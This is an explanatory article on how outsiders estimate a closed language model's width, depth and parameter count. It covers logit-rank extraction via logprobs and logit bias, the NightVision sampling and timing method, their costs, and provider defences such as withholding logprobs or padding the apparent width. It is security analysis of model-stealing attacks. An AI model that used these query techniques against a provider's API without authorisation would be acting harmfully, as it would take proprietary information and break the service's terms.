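# What an Outsider Gains from Knowing a Closed AI Model's Width, Depth and Size

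## What closed models keep secret and how to judge the value of a leak

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to their strongest models through an application programming interface (API), a service that takes in a customer's text and returns the model's reply. The customer never receives the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A model is closed if outsiders can use it only through such a service. When a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and its architecture is public too, because nobody can run the model without knowing how the weights fit together.

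Many developers of closed models also don't disclose a model's width, number of layers or number of weights. In 2024 two research groups showed that outsiders with an API account and a modest budget could work out the width of some of these models. Judging what an outsider can do with that number requires some idea of what it measures.

### How a transformer gets from tokens to probabilities

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A toy transformer might have a vocabulary of three tokens, *cat*, *dog* and *mat*. It replaces each token in the prompt with a vector, which in this toy is a list of two numbers. The length of that list is the model's width, or d, also called the "hidden dimension" or "embedding size", so the toy has d = 2. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each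 layer, a vector first picks up information from the vectors of earlier tokens, a step called attention, and then passes through a small neural network. Its length is the same after each layer. The number of layers is the model's depth, or L, and the toy has L = 2.

At the top of the stack the model has a final vector for the last position in the prompt; say it is (2, 1). To get from two numbers to scores for three tokens, the model multiplies this vector by its last-layer matrix, W, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every unit of width. Let the rows be (1, 0) for *cat*, (0, 1) for *dog* and (1, 1) for *mat*. Then:

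- *cat*: 1×2 + 0×1 = 2
- *dog*: 0×2 + 1×1 = 1
- *mat*: 1×2 + 1×1 = 3

These raw scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Here e², e¹ and e³ are about 7.4, 2.7 and 20.1, totaling 30.2, so the model gives *cat* 24%, *dog* 9% and *mat* 67%. It picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

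*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a model's output as softmax(W · g(prompt)), where W is the last matrix and g is everything that happens before it. In real models, the vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's first LLaMA models, for instance, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

The parameter count, N, is the number of weights in the model's layers and in the matrices at either end. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The total number of parameters can therefore be far larger than the number active on any one token, so one count is not enough. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models, gives 116.83 billion total and 5.13 billion active parameters for the larger model,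 and 20.91 billion total and 3.61 billion active for the smaller. Both have a width of 2,880.

### What developers withhold, and why

OpenAI has disclosed less about the models it sells. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer-style model but gives "no further details about the architecture (including model size)", hardware, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that went into training), dataset construction or training method. One graph shows how well OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from runs with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. The graph gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't work out the actual amount. Google's PaLM 2 report from the same year, quoted by Carlini and colleagues, likewise states that "details of [the] model size and architecture are withheld from external publication".

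OpenAI's stated reasons were the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. It also said it planned to share more technical details with third parties who could advise on how to weigh those reasons against the scientific value of openness.

The competitive reason is that these models cost a great deal to train, and a rival might save money by learning which design worked. The safety reason is vaguer. Carlini and colleagues take it to mean that attacks are easier when the attacker knows more. Finlayson (2026), in *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, a university lecture, lists money, liability, security and safety as the reasons for closing a model. His example under security is the white-box adversarial attack, in which the attacker uses the model's weights to calculate an input that will make it misbehave. That is a sound reason to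 keep the weights secret, but a much weaker reason to keep the width secret, since nobody can calculate such an input just from knowing that the width is 4,096. The argument could still hold in a weaker form if knowing a model's shape helped an attacker find a similar model to practise on, but someone would have to test that.

Disclosure has not improved much since. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the model information indicators, which include size and architecture. Anthropic is not on that list, which suggests that it earned at least one point in this group, though not necessarily for publishing a size. The average score across all indicators was 41, or 40 according to the accompanying paper, *The 2025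 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), down from 58 a year before. The 2025 edition also made several indicators harder to satisfy, which may explain part of the drop. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that the index covered OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3, which newer models have since overtaken.

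GPT-6 Astra is a fair example of a 2026 model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has three short paragraphs on data and training, which state that the company used diverse datasets, filtered them, and trained the model to reason through reinforcement learning. They give no width, depth or parameter count. European law also required OpenAI to publish its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form with three boxes for the quantity of training text. OpenAI ticked the top box, "More than 10 trillion tokens", which has no upper limit. The next box down covers 1 billion to 10 trillion. The form has no line for the model's size or shape.

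Companies also release a few details at product launches. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's statement that it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, at a site in Texas. To calculate training compute, an outsider would also need to know how long the chips ran and how busy they were. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* identifies the design as a sparse mixture of experts and the hardware as Google's own processors, TPUs. An outsider can tell from that label that the total and active parameter counts differ, but not what they are.

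Developers will release a lower bound on data, a rough count of chips, and the name of a model's design. OpenAI publishes figures for shape and size to two decimal places for its downloadable models, but keeps them secret for the models it sells.

### A number, a matrix and a working copy

"Part of the model has leaked" could mean several things, and the toy model helps distinguish them. Its width is 2, which anyone can write down and many other models share.

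In the toy model, the row for *mat* is the sum of the rows for *cat* and *dog*, so for any prompt the logit for *mat* is the sum of the other two logits. The three logits therefore always lie on one plane in three-dimensional space, and that plane is the output subspace. Another model with the same vocabulary and width might have *mat* equal to *cat* minus *dog*, which is a different plane. The width gives only the subspace's number of dimensions, whereas the subspace itself determines which combinations of logits the model can produce.

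Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, call this subspace the model's image. They took an output from one checkpoint (a saved state from partway through training) of Pythia-70m, a small open-weight model, and checked whether it fitted the subspaces of the checkpoints just before and after it, and of other similar models. The output fitted only the subspace of the checkpoint that produced it. All checkpoints of Pythia-70m have the same width, so knowing the width would not distinguish them. A customer can therefore use the subspace as a signature to check which model an API is serving. If the logits change but the subspace doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained some part of the model other than the last-layer matrix.

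The last-layer matrix determines the output subspace and contains only slightly more information than the subspace does. If someone doubled every entry of W in the toy and halved every final vector, the logits would stay the same, so an outsider couldn't detect the change. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last-layer matrices of OpenAI models only up to transformations of this kind.

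A working copy also needs g, all the layers underneath. In the larger gpt-oss model, the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to scores together hold 1.16 billion parameters, about 1% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get from the last layer to the one below, because their method depends on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication, unlike the earlier steps. In a post for general readers, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they answered "Probably not" to the question of whether their attack could be extended to steal the whole model. Distillation imitates a model by training another model on its outputs, and it requires neither the width nor any of the weights.

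### What the discoverers made of it

Carlini and colleagues offered several reasons why the last layer might be worth having. Width often goes along with total parameter count, and widths may also reveal how a developer's models compare in size. Knowing the layer makes the target slightly less of a black box, which might help later attacks. Extracting any weights at all also raised the worry that someone would find a way to extract more. They tested none of these possibilities, left attacks that exploit the stolen weights to future work, and concluded that there "appear to be no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer".

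The researchers still treated the discovery as a security hole. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports that they notified the vulnerable services in December 2023 and allowed a standard 90-day disclosure period, and that Google and OpenAI both changed their APIs before publication. They deleted the data they had extracted. They published the widths of three deprecated OpenAI models, reasoning that this could do no harm, but after talks with OpenAI they withheld the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. This difference suggests that OpenAI saw some value in a model's width while the model mattered commercially, though it may equally have been acting out of caution.

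Finlayson and colleagues, who had found the same weakness independently, concluded more optimistically that the benefits outweigh the harms to providers. They counted accountability as a benefit, because customers can detect unannounced changes and auditors can catch a company that resells someone else's open-weight model in breach of its licence, without anyone having to publish weights. They argued that knowing the width does not let a competitor recover the full last-layer matrix or improve its own model. Knowing the subspace does make it cheaper to collect a model's full outputs, which can be used to copy the model or reconstruct hidden prompts, but those threats already existed and "are only made more efficient".

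An attack that costs too much to run threatens nobody, but it may threaten quite a few people at a hundredth of the price. Finlayson and colleagues come close to saying this when they discuss defences. A provider can stop returning logprobs, the logarithms of the token probabilities, so that anyone who wants full outputs has to use a method so slow that the provider may feel safe. Finlayson and colleagues point out that knowing the output subspace makes the slow method feasible again. Greater efficiency therefore does some harm, and we would like to know how much.

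Neither group measured the value of the leak or compared an attack that used the leaked fact with one that didn't, so both verdicts rest on argument. At the end of their paper, Carlini and colleagues rightly ask whether these partial thefts threaten developers any more than ordinary black-box access, where an outsider sees only inputs and outputs, already does.

### The marginal-value test

Their question generalises into a test for any claim that an architectural fact is useful. Picture two outsiders who have the same access to a model, the same budget and the same public knowledge. One of them also has the fact. The marginal value of the fact is the difference in how well they do:

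marginal value = result(access, budget, fact) − result(access, budget)

The result to measure depends on the outsider's purpose. For someone estimating a model's size, it is the estimate's accuracy and margin of error. For an attacker, it might be the share of attempts that succeed or the number of queries a successful attack takes. Any money spent obtaining the fact reduces the gain.

The hardest part of comparing outsiders with and without a leaked fact is being fair to the one without it. That person can still read the published architectures of dozens of open-weight models and guess that a closed model resembles them. People were already estimating the sizes of OpenAI's models from benchmark scores in 2021, without a leak. Both outsiders must also have the same interface. The 2024 methods relied on API options that expose or adjust token scores, and those options are useful to an attacker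 by themselves. If only one outsider has them, gains from the interface will be wrongly attributed to knowing the width.

The value of knowing a model's output subspace is also easy to mistake for the value of knowing its width. Suppose an unnamed service is running one of the two gpt-oss models and an outsider wants to know which. Learning that the width is 2,880 wouldn't help, because both models have that width, although one has more than five times as many parameters as the other. A single complete set of next-token scores would identify the model, because the weights of both are public and the scores would fit the output subspace of only one.

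## How width and depth are measured from outside

An outsider can measure a closed model's width, d, because the last step of a transformer is a plain matrix multiplication. The model computes the scores for all the tokens in its vocabulary from the same d numbers, so anyone who collects enough scores can work out d. The scores don't reveal the number of layers in this way, so researchers have tried to estimate depth from how long a model takes to respond.

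### Why the scores reveal the width

Take the toy model with a width of 2 and add two tokens, *hat* and *rug*, so that the vocabulary has five. Suppose three prompts, A, B and C, lead to the final vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1). Multiplying each by the last-layer matrix W gives these logits:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cat* | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
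| *dog* | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| *mat* | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| *hat* | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| *rug* | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Column C is twice column A minus column B. For *hat*, 2 × 1 − (−2) = 4. This is because the final vector for C, (3, −1), is twice the vector for A, (2, 1), minus the vector for B, (1, 3), and matrix multiplication preserves that relation. The vectors for A and B don't lie on the same line, so every other vector of two numbers is a mix of them. Any further prompt would therefore only add another mix of columns A and B.

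The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a weighted sum of the others. In this example the rank is 2, although each column has five entries. In general, if H holds the final vectors of many prompts as its columns, the logits form the matrix Q = W · H. W has d columns, so the rank of Q is at most d. It equals d if W and H both have rank d. For H, this requires at least d sufficiently varied prompts.

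Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is ever an exact mix of the others, and the outsider uses singular values to tell real directions from noise. If each column is treated as a point in five-dimensional space, the first singular value measures how far the points extend along the direction in which they extend most. The second does the same for the best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. For the table above, the singular values are about 9.96, 5.63 and 0. An error of 0.01 in one entry would raise the third to at most 0.01, which is still hundreds of times smaller than the second. The width is the number of singular values before this sharp drop, which is two here.

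Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, every singular value was substantial, so the width could not be determined. With more, the number of substantial values stopped growing at 2,048. Across six open-weight models, the largest of them LLaMA 65B, the estimated width was exact or off by one for five of the six. Reducing LLaMA 7B's precision to 8 or 4 bits per weight made no meaningful difference.

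The sixth model, GPT-2 Small, has a width of 768, but the method measured 757. All 768 directions appeared at higher precision; about a dozen were so faint that ordinary rounding had hidden them. The method therefore measures the number of directions a model noticeably uses, which is nearly always its width.

APIs return logprobs rather than logits, but for any one prompt the two differ by the same amount for every token. Prompt A's logits of 2, 1, 3, 1 and 4 become logprobs of −2.47, −3.47, −1.47, −3.47 and −0.47, each lower by 4.47. Subtracting the average from each prompt's scores removes this shift. The outsider doesn't need scores for the whole vocabulary, because the scores for any set of somewhat more than d tokens will normally have the same rank as the full set.

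### The 2024 measurements

In early 2024, commercial APIs gave logprobs for only the few most likely tokens. Some also accepted a logit bias, a number that the customer could add to any token's score. A large bias moves an unlikely token into the group whose logprobs are returned, and the customer can then subtract the bias. Both research groups repeated this across the vocabulary to rebuild full sets of scores.

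Carlini and colleagues applied the method to five OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed that every width they found was exactly right.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of the width | Cost of the last-layer matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

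The estimates in the last column are for matrices that the researchers chose not to extract, to keep the weights secure. The researchers also found evidence that ada and babbage use LayerNorm, a common way for transformers to rescale the final vector just before the last layer. LayerNorm first subtracts the vector's average, which removes one direction of variation. This shows up as a drop in the last substantial singular value once the outsider has subtracted the average output, and both models showed that drop.

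Finlayson and colleagues measured another version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 for less than $1,000. Their method had found the exact widths of small Pythia models, which ranged from 512 to 1,024. For gpt-3.5-turbo they collected nearly 6,000 outputs, and the singular values dropped sharply between positions 4,600 and 4,650, which suggested a width in that range. They still guessed that the width was 4,096, partly because developers have traditionally set widths to powers of two (4,096 is 2¹²) and partly because errors in the data can only add directions, which makes the width look larger. If 504 of the outputs were corrupted, a model with a width of 4,096 would appear to have a width of 4,600. They had some reason to suspect such errors, because OpenAI's API gave slightly different scores when they repeated a query.

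Finlayson and colleagues' argument that the reading is an upper limit is sound, but their case for lowering the estimate to 4,096 is weaker. Developers often choose widths that are not powers of two. The width is 1,536 in babbage-002, 5,120 and 6,656 in two of the first LLaMA models, and 2,880 in both gpt-oss models. A width of 4,608, which is 9 × 512, would fit the observed range without assuming that corrupted outputs inflated it. OpenAI has not published the figure. The difference affects anything inferred from the width, including their guess that the model had about 7 billion active parameters.

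### Recovering the last layer

The calculation that gives the singular values also gives the output subspace, and with it most of the last-layer matrix, W. Carlini and colleagues obtained W · G, where G is an unknown invertible d × d matrix. An outsider can't determine G completely with any number of queries, for the same reason that they couldn't detect a doubling of W in the toy model if the final vectors were half as long.

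To check their result, the researchers found the G that best aligned their matrix with the real one. The remaining error was 5 × 10⁻⁴ for ada and 7 × 10⁻⁴ for babbage, compared with about 2 × 10⁻² for a random matrix in their tests on open-weight models. An outsider working alone couldn't do this alignment, since it requires the real matrix.

In principle an outsider can narrow G down. The rescaling step before the last layer places the final vectors approximately on a sphere centered at the origin. Multiplying a sphere by a matrix stretches it into an ellipsoid, whose shape shows how the matrix stretched the space, leaving only a rotation or reflection unknown. The outsider could then compare the lengths of tokens' rows in W and the angles between them, which an arbitrary G would distort. But fitting the ellipsoid means solving for d(d + 1)/2 unknowns, or 524,800 for a model as narrow as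 ada. Carlini and colleagues had no efficient way to do this at the widths they studied, though they got the approach to work on a small language model.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) discusses the ellipsoid and then looks one layer deeper. A curved line on paper is one-dimensional, but describing its path takes two directions. Similarly, if a model passes its vectors through a narrower nonlinear layer, the results can lie on a curved surface with few dimensions and still spread in many directions. Singular values give the number of directions, so they overstate how many dimensions pass through the narrow layer. Measuring the dimension of the surface itself reveals the bottleneck.

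### What the interfaces expose now

After the disclosure, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs that its API returned, which blocked the version of the attack that Carlini and colleagues had run on its models. They had already shown that the attack can work with logit bias alone, because the bias needed to make a token the top choice shows how far its score was below the highest score. Their best method without logprobs took 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times as many as the 0.25 that the blocked version took.

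By late 2026, access to logit bias and logprobs at OpenAI depended on the model. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's main interfaces, still lists a logit bias from −100 to 100 and logprobs for up to 20 of the most likely tokens, but warns that support varies, particularly for newer reasoning models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove every request for logprobs unless they have turned reasoning off. Customers can turn reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore return no logprobs.

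The interface doesn't always match the documentation. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers compared results for models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. They could generally get the logprob of the token the model had produced. When they asked for the logprobs of two or more of the most likely tokens, several models returned a server error, though one customer later found that GPT-5.4 returned 20. The customers thought the error was a bug, and it may well have been.

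### Width from single logprobs

In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed access to a single logprob per reply. They wrote that most providers had cut their APIs back to this and removed logit bias. That claim is too broad, given OpenAI's reference page, but it fairly describes the trend. Their method, NightVision, estimates width from single logprobs, and depth and parameter count from response times.

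Without logit bias, an outsider sees a token's score only when the model produces that token, so the table of scores has gaps in different places for different prompts. The rank argument requires a complete table with more than d tokens. NightVision therefore looks for a common set of tokens, each of which the model has produced at least once for every prompt in a large group.

Short strings of random characters from many scripts work well as prompts for this, because the model can't predict what comes next and spreads the probability over many tokens. Ordinary prompts are useless because the model gives nearly all the probability to a few continuations. For one random string, the 100 most likely tokens held 68% of the probability. Raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities, cut their share to 14%. The researchers sampled each prompt many times, then discarded the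 prompts and tokens with the most missing entries until they had a complete table of prompts and tokens.

The method is expensive because rare tokens appear only after many samples. Ellis and colleagues proved that if all tokens were equally likely, about V × ln(1 + D) samples per prompt would be enough, where V is the size of the vocabulary and D the number of prompts. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and the 20,000 prompts they used, that comes to about a million samples per prompt, or 20 billion calls. They tried up to a million samples per prompt.

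The singular values now decline smoothly instead of dropping abruptly at position d, so an algorithm has to pick the point where the curve bends and round it up to a multiple of 128. With too few samples, the bend appears too early. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose width is 4,096, the algorithm was still searching between 1,655 and 3,077 when the budget ran out.

### Depth from response times

Before a model writes anything, it has to process the prompt. In most transformers, attention compares each token with the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a long prompt roughly quadruples that part of the work in every layer. Ellis and colleagues model the response time T as

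T ≈ β · L · ℓ² · d + α

where L is the depth, ℓ the length of the prompt, d the width, and α and β are constants that depend on the hardware and software. They time models whose architecture they know in order to find the constants, then time the target at several prompt lengths and solve for L.

The timings give only the product of depth and width, so a wrong width estimate leads to a wrong depth estimate. For example, Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, a product of 131,072. An outsider with perfect timings who estimated the width as 2,560 would calculate a depth of 51 layers. NightVision then estimates the parameter count from its width and depth estimates, assuming that the model has the proportions of a typical open-weight model.

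### How accurate the estimates are

The researchers developed NightVision on seven open-weight models and tested it on 32 others, with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. Its average errors depend heavily on which models they included and whether they gave it the true width.

| Quantity | Models | Width used | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | All 32 | – | 23% |
| Width | Mixture-of-experts models | – | 9% |
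| Width | Larger models | – | about 40% |
| Depth | Larger models | estimated | about 25% |
| Parameter count | Larger models | estimated | about 65% |
| Depth and parameter count | 3 billion parameters or more | true | about 53% |

Only the rows marked "estimated" show what an outsider could do. The 53% figure in the paper's abstract is for an attacker who already knows the width. Oddly, the depth results were more accurate with the estimated width than with the true one. Ellis and colleagues don't explain this. The averages may cover different models, or errors in width and timing may have partly cancelled each other out.

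NightVision found the exact width of 4 of the 32 models and came within 10% for 12, but its estimates were off by 49% to 64% for the hardest dense models (those without experts). Given the width, it estimated the depth of Qwen2.5-7B to within about 16% and that of Qwen3-8B to within about 35%. For models under 3 billion parameters, the errors in depth and parameter count often exceeded 100%, probably because processing the prompt takes up too little of the total time.

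The 9% for mixture-of-experts models looks encouraging because many recent models have this design. Ellis and colleagues suggest that sending each token through only a few experts makes the pattern emerge sooner. A simpler possible explanation is that narrow models need fewer samples, and every mixture-of-experts model they tested has a width of 2,048 or less, even those with 30 billion parameters. The largest dense models they tested have about 8 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, so nobody knows how the method would do on anything wider.

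NightVision's estimates can be compared with a guess based on public knowledge. Of the 32 test models, 19 have at least 3 billion parameters. Guessing a width of 2,560 for each of these gives an average error of about 30%, which is better than NightVision's 40% for larger models. That guess was chosen with hindsight to suit this list, and it would be a poor one for a model far outside the range. Over all 32 models, NightVision is more accurate, with an average error of 23%, compared with 41% for guessing 2,048 every time. But on the larger models, which are closer to what companies sell, the measurement hasn't been shown to add anything to a sensible guess.

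### What it costs

Ellis and colleagues put the cost of NightVision at 12 to 190 times that of the earlier attack by Carlini and colleagues. This range covers only the 23 configurations in which NightVision got within 30% of the true width, so it leaves out the hardest cases. The comparison also uses a slower variant that Carlini and colleagues designed for a restricted API, rather than the version they ran on OpenAI's models. The earlier attack normally gives the width almost exactly, while the comparison accepted errors of up to 30% from NightVision.

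The median budget was about 4 × 10¹¹ tokens per model. OpenAI's product page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the median budget would cost about $4.4 million, including one output token per call. This figure only gives a sense of scale, because GPT-6 Astra returns no logprobs and the attack can't run on it. On a model at a tenth of the price, the attack would still cost over $400,000. The attack would also take around 10 billion calls, or nearly four months at a thousand calls a second, and the provider would very likely notice.

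The timing stage uses only 10 million tokens, which cost about $100 at the same input price, and more queries barely improve its result. But it requires the width as an input, and measuring the width accounts for nearly all of the total cost.

### Why a live service would be harder

No one has shown that NightVision works on a commercial service. Ellis and colleagues ran every model themselves, each on a single GPU, and timed one request at a time. A company may spread a model over many chips and process many customers' requests together, so the response time depends on other customers' traffic as well as the model. Some models also generate reasoning text before they answer, which adds a delay unrelated to the prompt's length.

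Calibration is a bigger obstacle. When the researchers used one type of GPU for the reference models and another for the target, the average error stayed at about 50%. But to convert between the two GPUs, they also timed a set of models on the target's hardware. An outsider would need the provider to serve several suitable models on the same hardware and software as the secret one.

The formula can also fail because of the model's design. The Qwen3.5 models replace some attention layers with a kind whose computation doesn't grow with the square of the prompt's length, and the formula needed separate constants for them. An outsider can't know in advance whether a closed model does the same. Two of IBM's Granite models accepted prompts of at most 4,096 tokens, too short for the formula to apply, and its errors for them were among the largest.

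### How a provider can hide or fake the width

The simplest defence is to remove options from the API. Finlayson and colleagues expected that removing logit bias would work but would also take away a useful tool, such as for blocking unwanted words. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or letting customers use logit bias or logprobs but not both in the same query. NightVision gets around all of these defences as long as the API returns one logprob per token. A provider can stop it by withholding logprobs entirely, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra, or by limiting the number of queries.

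A provider could also add noise to the scores, which would make them less useful to honest customers, or change the model so that its last step is no longer a single matrix multiplication from a narrow vector. Finlayson and colleagues point out that some existing designs avoid this bottleneck, but a provider would have to train a new model to adopt one.

A provider can also leave the API unchanged and make the model look wider than it is. In the toy model, the provider could add a third column of small weights to W and attach a random third number to every final vector. The scores would hardly change, but the third singular value would no longer be near zero, so the model would appear to have a width of 3. Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Small. They chose extra weights that were too small to affect its predictions noticeably but large enough to look real, and its width appeared to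 be 1,024 instead of 768. This defence requires no retraining. Because it can only increase the apparent width, a clear measurement still gives an upper limit, but an outsider needs the developer to confirm the true figure, as OpenAI did for the five models in 2024.

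## From width and depth to a parameter count

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices whose sides are the width or some multiple of it, and its layers usually all have the same shape. An outsider who knows the width, d, and the depth, L, can therefore estimate the parameter count by counting the weights in one layer and multiplying by L. This estimate is normally close for a dense model, but it can be too low by a factor of 40 or more for a large mixture-of-experts model.

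### The rule for a dense model

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the usual rule. Attention uses four matrices in each layer. Three of them turn a token's vector into a query, a key and a value, which the model uses to decide what to take from earlier tokens, and the fourth turns the result back into a vector of length d. Each has d × d entries, so attention has 4d² weights. The small network that follows stretches the vector to 4d numbers with one matrix and shrinks it back to d with another, which adds 8d². Over L layers:

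N ≈ 12 · L · d²

For the toy model with a width of 2 and two layers, that is 12 × 2 × 4 = 96 weights.

The rule leaves out the embeddings. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors has V × d entries. The last-layer matrix has the same number, so the two add 2Vd parameters. Some models use one matrix for both and add only Vd. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings because their results followed a cleaner pattern without them. As *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out, the later Chinchilla study counted them, so a published N may or may not include embeddings.

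### The formula for Llama-style models

Most newer models depart from this layout in two ways. Attention runs as many parallel heads, and several heads now share one set of keys and values, which makes those two matrices smaller. The small network has also gained a third matrix, a gate that controls how much of each number passes through. Ellis and colleagues count the parameters of such a model like this:

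N = 2Vd + L · (2 + 2r + 3m) · d² + (2L + 1) · d

Here r is the number of key-value heads divided by the number of attention heads, and m is the inner size of the small network divided by the width. The last term counts the weights that rescale vectors between steps.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the 8B model a width of 4,096, 32 layers, 8 key-value heads for 32 attention heads, and an inner size of 14,336. That makes r = 1/4 and m = 3.5. With its vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the count is:

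| Part of Llama 3 8B | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and last-layer matrix | 2Vd | 1.05 billion |
| Queries and attention output | 2Ld² | 1.07 billion |
| Keys and values | 2rLd² | 0.27 billion |
| Small networks | 3mLd² | 5.64 billion |
| Rescaling | (2L + 1)d | 0.0003 billion |
| Total | | 8.03 billion |

The layers hold 6.98 billion of these parameters. The simpler rule gives 6.44 billion for the layers and 7.49 billion with embeddings, so its total is 7% too low. For the 405B model in the same family, the total is 1% too high.

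The rule does worse on models with unusual proportions. The multiplier on Ld² is 13 for Llama 3 8B, but 10.7 for Llama-3.2-3B and 18.6 for SmolLM3-3B, a small model from Hugging Face. Llama-3.2-3B has 3.21 billion parameters and SmolLM3-3B has 3.08 billion, but the rule, with embeddings included, gives 3.6 billion and 2.1 billion. An outsider who knew the exact width and depth of SmolLM3-3B would therefore still underestimate its size by a third.

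For a closed model, the outsider has to guess r and m. Ellis and colleagues took the real ratios from a registry of known models where they could, and otherwise used those of Llama 3 8B. An outsider studying an unpublished model could not look up the real ratios, so their parameter counts would probably have larger errors than the ones reported.

### How errors in width and depth carry over

Suppose the outsider knows the depth but overestimates the width by 10%. The layer term contains d², so it grows by 21% (1.1² = 1.21), while the embeddings grow by only 10%. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated total is 9.6 billion parameters instead of 8.03 billion, about 20% too high.

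The error is smaller when the depth comes from response times. Since timing gives only the product S = L · d, a width that is 10% too high makes the depth about 9% too low. With c as the multiplier, the layer term becomes

c · (S / d) · d² = c · S · d

which contains d only once. A 10% error in width now causes a 10% error in the count.

An outsider who learns the true depth can therefore end up with a worse estimate. The outsider who took the width of Llama-3.1-8B to be 2,560, and so calculated 51 layers, would estimate about 5.0 billion parameters, which is 38% too low. Correcting only the depth would lower the estimate to 3.4 billion, 58% too low, because the overestimated depth had partly offset the underestimated width.

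Timing errors don't cancel like this, and they affect the layer term in full. When Ellis and colleagues supplied the true width of OLMo-3-7B, their depth estimate was off by about 20% and their parameter count by 18%. The count was slightly more accurate because it includes the embeddings, whose size doesn't depend on depth.

Designs that don't fit the timing formula, such as Qwen3.5, could cause much larger errors. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, has 93 layers, 69 of which use a form of attention that needs less computation. An outsider who applied the formula without knowing this might well estimate a depth closer to 24, the number of remaining layers, than to 93.

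### What the width supports without the depth

An outsider who knows only the width has to assume a depth. The three Llama 3 models have widths of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 and depths of 32, 80 and 126, or one layer for every 100 to 130 units of width. If L is d/128, the rule becomes N ≈ 12d³/128. This estimate depends on the cube of the width, so a width that is 10% too high makes the parameter count 33% too high.

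Finlayson and colleagues relied on such a convention to estimate the size of gpt-3.5-turbo. They had guessed that its width was 4,096, and most known transformers of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they inferred that it probably has a similar number of active parameters.

For dense models, the convention has held up fairly well. Among those that Ellis and colleagues tested, models with a width of 4,096 have 7.3 to 9.65 billion parameters and 32 to 40 layers. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) lists the same width for Falcon-11B, so 7 to 11 billion is a reasonable range. It also lists a width of 4,544 for Falcon-7B, which makes that model wider than Falcon-11B despite having fewer parameters. The spread is proportionally larger at a width of 2,048, from 1.24 billion for Llama-3.2-1B to 3.09 billion for Qwen2.5-3B.

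The estimated parameter count also depends on the guessed width. For gpt-3.5-turbo, a width of 4,608 fits the measurement better than 4,096, and it raises the cube rule's estimate from 6.4 billion to 9.2 billion parameters, excluding embeddings.

Finlayson and colleagues also argued that any other size would make the model abnormally narrow or wide, and that such models often perform worse. Experiments by Kaplan and colleagues only modestly support this. They compared a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 to one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. By the 12Ld² rule, the first has only 1.3 billion parameters, although it is wider than 4,096. Its loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was within 3% of the other's after adjustment for the small difference in size.

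In the same experiments, doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, so a 3% higher loss is roughly what a developer would get from a model with a third fewer parameters. That gives developers a reason to avoid extreme shapes, but it doesn't rule out a somewhat deeper or shallower gpt-3.5-turbo.

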